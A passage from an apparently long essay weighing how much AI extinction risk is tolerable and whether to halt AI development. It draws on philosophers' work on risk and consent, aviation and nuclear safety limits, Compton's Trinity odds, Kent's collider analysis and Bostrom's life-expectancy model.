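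The point about other goods is correct if extinction is certain, because nobody can enjoy a cure after dying. But it doesn't follow that a small chance of extinction outweighs every benefit, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself settle how to rank chances of those outcomes. Most people think their own death would be far worse than losing half an hour, yet they will still cycle to the shop instead of walking to save that time, even if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, cycling is slightly more likely to kill them.

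The cyclist, however, risks only one life and has chosen to do so. The taxi driver in Häggström's example at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the drawbridge, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent before a risky operation, so it seems natural to ask the same of AI companies.

Häggström finds that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't transfer well. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that if everyone affected has a veto, no project that affects many people can go ahead. If they don't have one, he thought, it is misleading to speak of informed consent, because people can't opt out. With a veto, a single objector could have stopped any railway or power station, and a dying patient who refused to give up a possible cure might block a halt to AI. A supporter of the consent version of the argument has to answer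 that withholding a benefit from someone is different from putting their life at risk. Many people believe this about ordinary cases, but it is a moral premise that not everyone accepts.

Häggström instead asks for collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and well-informed voters. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed. Such an election would still expose the losing side to a risk it had rejected. The voters of one country also could not consent for the rest of humanity. Americans, who elect the government with the most influence over the leading companies, are about 4% of the world's population.

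According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson instead proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this condition, because most people both create the danger and benefit from the traffic. Frontier AI now looks much worse, since a few companies make the decisions and collect most of the profits while everyone shares the danger. Governments could change this by taxing the profits and putting the decisions to a vote, without changing the probability of extinction.

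When a factory pollutes the air, most people gain a little and an unlucky few die, which is hard to justify to those few. Extinction lacks this common kind of unfairness, because it would kill everyone. The complaint about consent must therefore be mainly about who decides and who profits.

The people who decide still have a reason to be cautious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens argues that someone choosing on another person's behalf may reasonably take less risk than that person would. An executive who would accept a 10% chance of dying in return for a cure for ageing can't just apply the same tolerance to 8 billion others. This is a reason to set p* low, but not to set it at zero.

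### Absolute rules and uncertain outcomes

Literal zero has the same structure as moral views based on what philosophers call lexical priority. In a dictionary, every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Similarly, a consideration with lexical priority over another outweighs any amount of it. If avoiding extinction has this priority over health and wealth, no amount of either can justify causing extinction.

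This is clear enough when people know what their actions will do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what such a rule requires when an act only might break it. He finds three possible answers, all of which cause problems.

If any probability above zero counts, an absolute rule forbids nearly everything, because almost every act has some minute chance of breaking it. Huemer gives the example of a duty to keep promises. Whatever a person does today might break a promise they made years ago and forgot. An absolute ban on risking extinction has the same problem, as Häggström's remark about crossing a street suggests.

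A defender might reply that when every option carries some risk, people should pick the one with the lowest probability of extinction. That avoids paralysis but gives extinction unlimited weight. Humanity would have to spend everything beyond bare necessities on asteroid defence, bunkers and disease control for as long as the spending lowered the risk at all. Huemer describes a similar result for the view that great art is worth more than any amount of lesser goods, which would require all charitable money to go to art schools in case they produced one more masterpiece. The revised rule would also favour a halt only if halting lowered the total probability of extinction.

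At the other extreme, the rule might apply only when extinction is certain. It would then almost never apply, and even Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% would not be high enough.

The remaining answer is a cut-off above which no benefit can justify a risk, though good enough benefits can justify risks below it. The negligible-risk version takes this form, which seems the most sensible, but it has a problem with projects that involve several steps.

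Take a cut-off of 1% and a developer who plans two releases, each with an independent 0.6% chance of causing extinction. Each is below the cut-off, so each is permissible if the benefits are large enough, whether or not the other goes ahead. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² = 0.011964

or about 1.2%, which is above the cut-off. The rule permits each release but forbids the pair. A company that wanted to launch a single system with a 1.2% risk could get round the ban by dividing the project into two stages and asking permission for each.

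Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with a story about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral code permits killing a murderer but never an innocent person, and either skier may be innocent because they are unaware of the danger. If the chance of innocence is just below the cut-off for each skier, the marksman may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above the cut-off. The marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet, and it would be strange if the marksman were allowed to shoot them separately but not together.

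An obvious fix is to apply the cut-off to the whole series, but Huemer objects that this would abolish criminal courts. Suppose the cut-off for punishing the innocent were 1%, and courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was one in 100,000. Over a million convictions, they would still punish about ten innocent people on average. The chance of punishing at least one would be almost 100%, so the rule would forbid the whole system. Huemer also asks whose acts should count. If other people's do, someone may lose permission to act because a stranger took a risk yesterday. If they don't, ten AI companies could each take a separate 1% risk, for a combined risk of 9.6%.

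Huemer's objection seems weaker for extinction than for courts. A large court system will make mistakes and carry on, so it is absurd to cap the chance of its ever making one. Humanity can go extinct only once, and it is not absurd to cap the total chance of that at 1% over, say, the next fifty years. A company might find that its rivals had used up the allowance, which would be awkward, but countries face the same difficulty when they share a limit on fishing or carbon emissions. Such a cap would require a single body to track the total risk from all developers, because separate promises by individual companies would not be enough.

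Another repair applies the cut-off to the total risk each person faces instead of the risk of each act. This helps in courts, because a million trials mostly put different defendants at risk, so no single defendant faces much danger. It can't help with extinction, because every dangerous release threatens the same 8 billion people. It also doesn't account for how many people share the risk. A 1% cut-off would forbid an act with a 1.1% chance of killing one person and allow one with a 0.9% chance of killing everybody.

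Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends cut-offs and tries to derive one instead of picking a number. He imagines someone who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would prefer to go to a match. For this person, keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any loss. If the promise exists with probability p, going to the house has probability p of the best outcome, a kept promise, and going to the match has no chance of it. The chance of an outcome at least as good as an innocent afternoon at the match is p for the house and 1 − p for the match. So the house offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome only if p is at least 50%.

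A 50% limit is of little use to someone who thinks any chance of extinction is too much. Yudkowsky and Soares were willing to accept a risk of almost 50% in 2022. Tarsney presents the limit as the minimum restriction that a believer in absolute rules must accept, and leaves room for a stricter one on other grounds. He handles the skier case by judging each choice separately, so two permissible shots remain permissible together. He admits the strange consequence that the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Likewise, a company could launch its 1.2% system only if it could have launched it in two halves.

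Huemer prefers to give up infinite weights altogether. Extinction can be an enormous loss, far greater than the loss of any ordinary good, and still have a finite weight that people multiply by its probability. If L is the loss from extinction and b the benefit of going ahead, the risk is worth taking roughly when pL is less than b. The tolerance is then

p* = b / L

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep something close to an absolute rule within this framework. Suppose that benefits can never add up to more than 100 units, however many people they reach, and that the forbidden outcome is a loss of 1,000. No benefit could then justify making that outcome certain, but a large enough one could justify up to a 10% chance of it. This keeps the plausible idea that extinction is worse than any benefit is good, but drops the claim that any chance of it is too much.

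By the same formula, a limit of one in 100 million implies that extinction would be 100 million times as bad as the benefits would be good. If extinction means losing Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, and the benefit is worth as much as the lives of all 8 billion people now alive, the ratio is 1.25 million, which gives a tolerance of about one in a million. AI could also benefit those future people, which would raise the tolerance.

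### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of reasoning the same way, using the size of the possible loss to make up for a far-fetched story.

The accusation has some force against a demand for literally zero risk. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, recalls that in 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler went to court to stop physicists at CERN from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, in case it made a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Most physicists called this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. If any chance is too much, Rössler should have won. Häggström notes that Bostrom also has much larger estimates of the future population, which assume that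 people settle other galaxies or run minds on computers. With some of those estimates, even a 10^-30 chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of trillions of lives, and acting on such calculations would rule out even ordinary things like crossing a street.

Häggström is cautious even about less extreme cases. If a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes that figure seriously, but won't call releasing the model wrong on that basis alone while decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses.

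A rule that ignores probabilities below some level should apply to extinction as a whole, not to each way it might happen. Otherwise the result depends on how someone divides the possibilities, and small risks can add up. With a 1% cut-off, a person could list five separate ways in which AI might kill everyone, give each a 0.6% chance and ignore them all, although together they come to about 3%.

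Leben requires a danger to be plausible before Pascal's reasoning applies. He thinks AI passes this test and the collider may not. He then supposes that extinction would be an infinite loss, so no finite benefit could justify building AI. But he also finds it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to survive some other threat, so not building it could also lead to an infinite loss. He concludes that the two potential losses cancel out, leaving the ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, as the reason to favour AI.

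This objection exposes a weakness in versions of the argument that consider only the risk of building AI, but the two risks cancel only because extinction is treated as an infinite loss. If building AI carried a 10% chance of extinction and not building it carried a 0.1% chance, most people would consider building it far riskier. Multiplying either probability by an infinite loss, however, gives the same infinite expected loss. Treating the loss as finite, or comparing only the probabilities, would favour not building.

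The accusation that this argument is a Pascal's wager doesn't apply to anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, or even 1%. Businesses and patients act on chances of that size all the time. Yudkowsky once complained on a forum that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's wager. He was responding to a claim that a case for MIRI's work relied on a chance of 1 in 2,000. He wrote that he does not start long-term projects on odds that low, "though I sometimes avoid doing things for dangers that small".

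Yudkowsky, then, accepts a much smaller probability as a reason to refrain than as a reason to act. A halt can count as either. A researcher who resigns or a company that cancels a training run is mostly refraining, and a 1 in 2,000 chance could be reason enough. A worldwide halt with inspectors, chip controls and sanctions would take years of effort by people who could work on something else, so someone with his attitude would want a higher probability before starting it.

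### Precaution and the worst case

Environmental law has a more practical way to handle dangers that nobody can estimate, called the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem quotes several versions of it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*. The mildest, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A much stronger version calls for action against any activity with a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe.

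Hunt and Yampolskiy use the principle to demand positive proof of safety before a company deploys a system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* classifies such reversals of the burden of proof as procedural. A reversal of this kind determines who must produce the evidence, but not how much is enough. A company would bear the burden of proof whether it had to show that the risk was below 1% or below one in 100 million, but it would have a realistic chance of meeting only the first standard.

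The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) raised a serious objection to the strongest form of this argument, in which the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies precautions. He pointed out that it is always possible that the precautions will themselves lead to catastrophe in the long run. He compared this with the familiar reply to Pascal that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to be safe.

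An equivalent case is easy to construct for AI. A halt might push development into a secret military laboratory, start a war over enforcement, or leave humanity without the AI it needed to stop an engineered plague. If a bare possibility of extinction is enough to forbid building AI, then these possibilities, however unlikely, are enough to forbid a halt, and the principle rules out both options.

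Stephen Gardiner defended a limited form of worst-case reasoning in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He adapted John Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner considered the rule reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the other options. He also required the outcomes to be realistic, which excludes Rössler's black hole and most of the far-fetched scenarios that Manson's objection relies on.

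AI probably meets the condition that no reliable probabilities are available, since experts' estimates of the risk run from almost nothing to almost 100%. But anyone who relies on this condition can't also insist that catastrophe is nearly certain. A campaigner who uses both arguments has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to show that catastrophe is nearly certain or too poor to support any estimate.

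People can hardly accept extinction, but they disagree more about whether it is a realistic outcome. LeCun would say it isn't, while many of the researchers who build these systems say it is. Gardiner's condition requires only that the outcome be a realistic possibility, not that it be likely.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care fairly little whether AI transforms medicine in ten years or in thirty, but someone with motor neurone disease would care a great deal. The condition is easier to meet for a pause, which delays the gains, than for a permanent ban, which gives them up. Worst-case reasoning therefore supports a pause better than it supports Yampolskiy's permanent ban.

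Maximin also compares the worst outcome of halting with the worst outcome of continuing. If extinction is a realistic outcome of both, the worst cases are equally bad and the rule favours neither option. One commenter on the forum post thought that extinction from anything except AI was extremely unlikely for decades, and that most other disasters would leave survivors. If that is right, the worst realistic outcome of a halt is better than extinction, and Gardiner's rule favours halting. But if a badly run halt could realistically lead to somebody building superintelligence in secret, the worst cases are again equally bad.

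Not everyone accepts Gardiner's framework. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his principle captures people's intuitions about the central cases and argues that precaution is a collection of different practices with no common scale of strength. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for such arguments than ignorance of the odds. It also describes versions of them that give the worst outcome extra weight without ignoring the others. This weighting seems closer to how most people think about extinction. It lets someone demand a halt at a known risk of 1%, which Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities would not cover, and still accept a risk of one in a billion.

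### What each version needs to be true

A standard of literally zero extinction risk assumes that avoiding extinction outranks every other good, however small the chance of extinction. It also assumes that a halt would add no extinction risk of its own, or would at least lower the total, because otherwise the standard would rule out the halt too. Since no research can reduce the risk from AI to exactly zero, supporters of this standard have to accept a permanent ban.

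The negligible-risk version of the argument needs a defensible limit and a way to apply it to all developers together over a stated period. The real risk must also be above that limit. If the limit is one in 100 million a year, most people who take the danger seriously would grant that it is. But nobody has a method that could show that the risk is that small for a machine that has never existed. In practice, the outcome would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to prove that the risk was below the limit, they couldn't build, and if their critics had to prove that it was above, the limit would have no effect until the danger was already plain.

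The consent version requires only that the risk be large enough to count as a gamble and that the people exposed to it have not authorised anyone to take it. That makes it the easiest of the three versions to defend today. It is also the only one whose objection a vote could remove. If a fair and well-informed process representing everybody approved a 5% risk, supporters of the other two versions would still want a halt, but someone who objected only to the lack of consent would no longer have a reason to want one.

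## The argument from ordinary safety standards

Someone who accepts the safety-standard argument can support a halt even if they put the chance that AI kills everyone at only 1%, 10% or 25%. The argument requires a limit on acceptable risk, which its supporters usually take from another industry.

In a forum thread titled *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a supporter of a pause wrote that even a 1% chance of death as collateral damage would be totally unacceptable from any other industry. The supporter argued that people who tolerate that risk from AI should, to be consistent, scrap nearly all industrial regulation. In the same thread, Greg Colbourn asked critics how low the probability of doom would have to be for them not to want a pause.

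### What regulators allow

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. Under its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition, which normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people, must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit applies to each such condition separately, so it is much lower than the chance that the aircraft crashes.

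The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted such failures on Concorde to cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA still uses the number because aircraft have proved acceptably safe under it, but says it is not a goal for accident rates.

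The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has different limits for different events. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission decided in 1983 that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. It dropped that figure from its final policy in 1986, though a later NRC paper still refers to it as a subsidiary goal. The 1986 policy proposed a limit of one in a million per year of reactor operation for a large release of radioactive material.

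The 1986 policy also limits the danger to individuals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. That limit is roughly one in two million per year.

Hubinger's 10% is for a decade. If the risk were constant, it would be about 1.2 in a million per hour, or 12 times the limit for all of Concorde's systems together. The gap is much larger over the whole decade, because people spend only a small part of it flying. Someone who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the Concorde limit has about a one in 10,000 chance of a severe accident from system failure over ten years, and 10% is 1,000 times that. For a person living beside a reactor that just meets the objective for prompt deaths, the ten-year risk is about one in 200,000, so 10% is 20,000 times as high.

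### Where the comparison fails

Aviation and nuclear limits are for accidents that leave nearly everyone alive. Regulators can revise their rules after such an accident, but no one could after an extinction. If 100 reactors each had a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a core melt, there would be about one melt a century. A regulator can accept that, because a core melt need not kill anyone outside the plant and the operators of the other 99 reactors can learn from it. The NRC's safety goals came partly from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, as its advisers called for numerical goals shortly afterward, in 1979.

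A limit of one in 10,000 therefore seems too lenient for extinction if it is taken from the limit for core melts. The NRC's advisers also proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, and extinction would be the most extreme case.

But the benefits of AI could justify a looser limit. Regulators set limits with some idea of what people gain from an activity and what they would use instead. The NRC's advisers, for example, estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generated. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. If AI could cure diseases that nothing else would cure for decades, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from nuclear power, which is one of several ways to make electricity.

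Grounding an aircraft also reliably protects its passengers, whereas people disagree about whether halting AI would make anyone safer.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could end the world by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory.

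The odds people now quote come from the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton, published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the first bomb test. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the same threshold. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as high.

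Neither number seems to come from a real calculation. The Los Alamos report on the problem argued from established physics that nobody should expect a runaway reaction, but Kent found no probability estimate in it and nothing from which to derive one.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave two explanations for the figure. In reply to a 1975 article, he said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton (quoted in Horgan). In 2000, he suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless. But Compton had only three years to correct it before he died in 1962.

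The interview is therefore poor evidence about the physics. It may show how much risk one senior official considered tolerable in wartime, when he and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945.

The story has nevertheless become a model for AI. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT want companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Häggström compares the Los Alamos report, which ended by calling for further work, with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, said further research was needed, and released the model.

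The comparison is limited because the physicists could calculate how quickly a fireball would lose heat, while nobody has a similarly reliable theory of what a superintelligence would do. Even with good physics, bomb designers sometimes made large mistakes. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

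### Kent on particle colliders

The physicists who assessed a new collider at Brookhaven in New York published numbers for the risk, but Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought they had badly misjudged what those numbers meant. The fear was that the collider would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could absorb ordinary nuclei, grow and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate.

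One group used evidence from stars to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million. The other group used evidence from the Moon and got limits between 2 in 10 billion and 1 in 10,000, depending on its assumptions. It wrote in its first draft that even the 1 in 10,000 case left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group revised its figures and removed the reassurance. As Kent understood it, the US government had already approved the experiments, partly because of the first draft.

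These figures are upper bounds, so all are consistent with a true risk of zero. Kent proposed judging a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in 100 million meant an expected 120 deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain. The leader of a CERN panel on the subject called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population.

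Kent then derived a limit from British rules on nuclear waste. These called for operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. Keeping the expected number of deaths the same for an accident that killed everyone gives

(5 × 10⁻⁶) / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years, he reached 10⁻²².

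Kent considered several objections, including that he had ignored the benefits of the research. He accepted that benefits could justify some risk, but not that they could make the risk negligible. He also considered the "asteroid test", which allows an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year by his more cautious estimate. Russell's limit for AI draws on a similar comparison. Kent was unpersuaded by the test, arguing that the fact that everyone eventually dies of something doesn't excuse an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the danger.

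A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would be hard to apply because the argument that a risk is that low could itself be mistaken. Kent warned in another paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that even a one in a million chance of a mistake in the safety argument is alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out global catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies the same concern to collider safety. If every argument has at least a one in a million chance of being wrong, no single argument can establish a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. For AI, a limit that low would in practice amount to a ban.

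His advice about procedure is easier to apply. He wanted people to agree on acceptable levels of risk before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the result. Otherwise the researchers who want to go ahead also decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did at Brookhaven.

### Advocates who name a tolerance

Few campaigners say what risk they would accept. Joseph Miller of PauseAI did, on a forum before OpenAI released GPT-5. Asked when he would be willing to unpause AI, he said about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model would be acceptable, given the benefits. He guessed that GPT-5 carried about that much risk, so he would have been content for OpenAI to release it and then pause. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and did not pause.

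One reader called this "wild", since a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Another replied that Miller had been weighing AI against other threats to humanity, where every option involves enormous expected losses. Miller had said he would accept more risk if there were a concrete plan to use AI against engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers, but he thought it more likely that AI would make those dangers worse before it made them better.

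Another commenter put the expected toll at about 68 million, because AI could also cause disasters that kill many people but not everyone. That point is reasonable, but his calculation used a statistical pattern from war deaths, and the way he applied it implied that every new model would kill at least 25 million people. The 800,000 figure is a better guide to what Miller had accepted, although it leaves out the smaller disasters.

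Kent said no sane person would offer the public this same risk, 1 in 10,000, as a comfortable margin. Miller didn't call it comfortable, and AI could bring far greater benefits than a collider. Still, it is striking that Miller, who campaigns for a pause, was willing to accept for a single product a risk that Kent considered indefensible in a physics experiment.

In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, Gloor sets no fixed limit on acceptable risk, because his case depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. In his example, the risk falls from 5% to 4%, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying AI's benefits by five years would lead to more than 80 million deaths if AI would have prevented over a quarter of the deaths in that period. If we count only people alive today, Gloor's pause is clearly worthwhile only if AI's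 medical benefits would be slower or smaller than that. Including future generations would make his case much stronger.

A commenter also warned Gloor that if campaigners tried to stop GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 and nothing terrible happened, people could come to ridicule the idea of a pause before the world really needed one. Gloor agreed that timing is important. The safety-standard argument is especially vulnerable to this problem because, if each model carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, almost every warning will look like a false alarm.

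### How wrong the estimate can be

The argument's main strength is the gap between the estimates and the limits. With an estimate of 10% and a limit of 1 in 10,000,

0.10 / 0.0001 = 1,000

Even if the estimate were 500 times too high, the true risk would still be double the limit. A sceptic might give a 99% chance that the worry is baseless and a 1% chance that the 10% estimate is right. The sceptic's overall estimate would then be 0.1%, ten times the limit. To bring it down to the limit, the sceptic would have to be 99.9% sure that the worry was baseless.

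But this compares a risk for a decade with a limit for one model. If companies released 100 new models in ten years, each with Miller's maximum risk, the total risk would be about 1%. The case for a halt would then fail if the estimate were more than ten times too high. The table shows the same calculation for several limits, treating each as the most risk someone would accept over the whole decade.

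| Tolerance for the decade | Margin if the estimate is 25% | Margin if it is 10% | Margin if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Aaronson) | 12.5 times | 5 times | Below the limit |
| About 1% (Miller, 100 models) | 25 times | 10 times | None |
| 1 in 10,000 (Miller, one model) | 2,500 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| 3 in a million (Compton, in Kent's version) | 83,000 times | 33,000 times | 3,300 times |
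| 1 in 10 million (Russell's yearly limit over ten years) | 2.5 million times | 1 million times | 100,000 times |

A strict limit on acceptable risk therefore makes a halt easy to defend, even if the risk estimate is very rough. With Aaronson's 2% limit, the estimate must be accurate enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

The margin can also disappear when people judge one model at a time. Miller's guess at the risk from GPT-5 equaled his limit, so a slightly higher guess would have led him to oppose its release. Another participant in the discussion put the risk at about 1%, a hundred times Miller's figure.

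### Observed failures and personal judgement

The main objection is that this comparison uses two different kinds of number. In the thread on criticisms of PauseAI, a critic argued that industrial rules rest on statistical averages, whereas a p(doom) comes from multiplying "subjective-Bayesian guesses". Airlines have flown enough hours to show roughly how often aircraft crash, but there is no similar record of how often civilisations survive building superintelligence.

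But regulators also rely on judgement, particularly for the worst accidents. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours, so manufacturers can't test a new design against the FAA's limit directly. The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was made for convenience. When the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, it acknowledged that many of the uncertainties came from a lack of experience with severe accidents. Its advisers had said in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision.

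This reply shows that regulators can act on judgement, but it doesn't make a p(doom) as reliable as an engineer's calculation. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a sensor fails, then combine those rates to estimate how often a whole system will. Analysts have no such rates for a superintelligence, and a researcher's 10% may rest on little more than how hard the problem looks.

A stronger reply is that poor data counts against the applicant. The FAA expects manufacturers to build in extra caution when they cannot validate a safety-critical assumption. It also normally rejects any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however low the calculated probability. If a manufacturer's own safety staff thought a new aircraft had a 10% chance of killing its passengers, inspectors would ground it without first verifying the 10%, and keep it grounded until the manufacturer showed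 that it was safe.

Critics can answer that aviation didn't start with such strict standards. British regulators derived Concorde's limits from decades of flying, during which many people died in crashes. If governments had demanded a one-in-a-billion limit in 1910, nobody would have flown. This is a fair warning against applying a mature industry's standards to a new one. But early aviators could crash without endangering everyone else, so the world could survive their accidents and learn from them.

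The critic in the thread also thought the argument would apply to too many other risks. Climate change, the collapse of biodiversity and natural pandemics might each carry a 1% risk of global catastrophe, yet hardly any environmentalists want to stop all industry at once. The supporter of a pause replied that carbon dioxide does its damage slowly, so emissions can be cut gradually, whereas the mere existence of an unaligned superintelligence could be fatal. If so, gradual measures might work for the climate but come too late for AI. Safety regulators, too, usually prefer a repair to a ban, so even a risk a thousand times over the limit justifies a halt only if developers cannot reduce it quickly enough while they keep building.

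## The case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today will not live long even if AI is halted. He is objecting to a comparison that people who argue for a halt tend to make, between a future in which AI may kill everyone and one in which people go on living. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too, mostly within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases and ageing that he expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure.

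He therefore compares the choice to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, which offers the player nothing. Without a bypass, a patient with advanced heart disease might live several more months, with a small daily risk of dying that adds up. The operation could kill the patient the same day, but if it works it brings many healthy years. A sensible patient would ask how bad the odds are, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon is likely to become available soon.

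Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. If everyone dies, the loss in his calculation is the remaining years of about 8 billion people. This is a surprising choice, since much of his earlier work is about the enormous number of possible future lives. In a note at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse that perspective too but left it out because the text was already long. In discussion of the paper, he said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but sees it as one possible part of a better view.

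### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live about 1,400 more years on average.

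If a launch has probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The general version is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. Life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If q0 and q1 are equal, they cancel out and the limit is 97.1%. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%.

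The result doesn't depend on 1,400-year lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would still be 33%, which is the highest risk accepted by D, the imaginary person who thinks the risk is 10% and opposes a halt. The limit would fall to 10% only if superintelligence added less than four and a half years to the average life, and to 1% only if it added less than five months. Somebody who refuses a 1% risk must therefore either expect very little from AI medicine or care about something other than how many years living people have left on average.

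Bostrom told a critic that the model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable". It shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. It does not account for who gets the extra years or whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. His warning is fair, but the paper encourages the misreading by heading its table of these risk limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

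### How long to wait

People can also wait and launch later. In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected deaths from AI than it allows from everything else. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to

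(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

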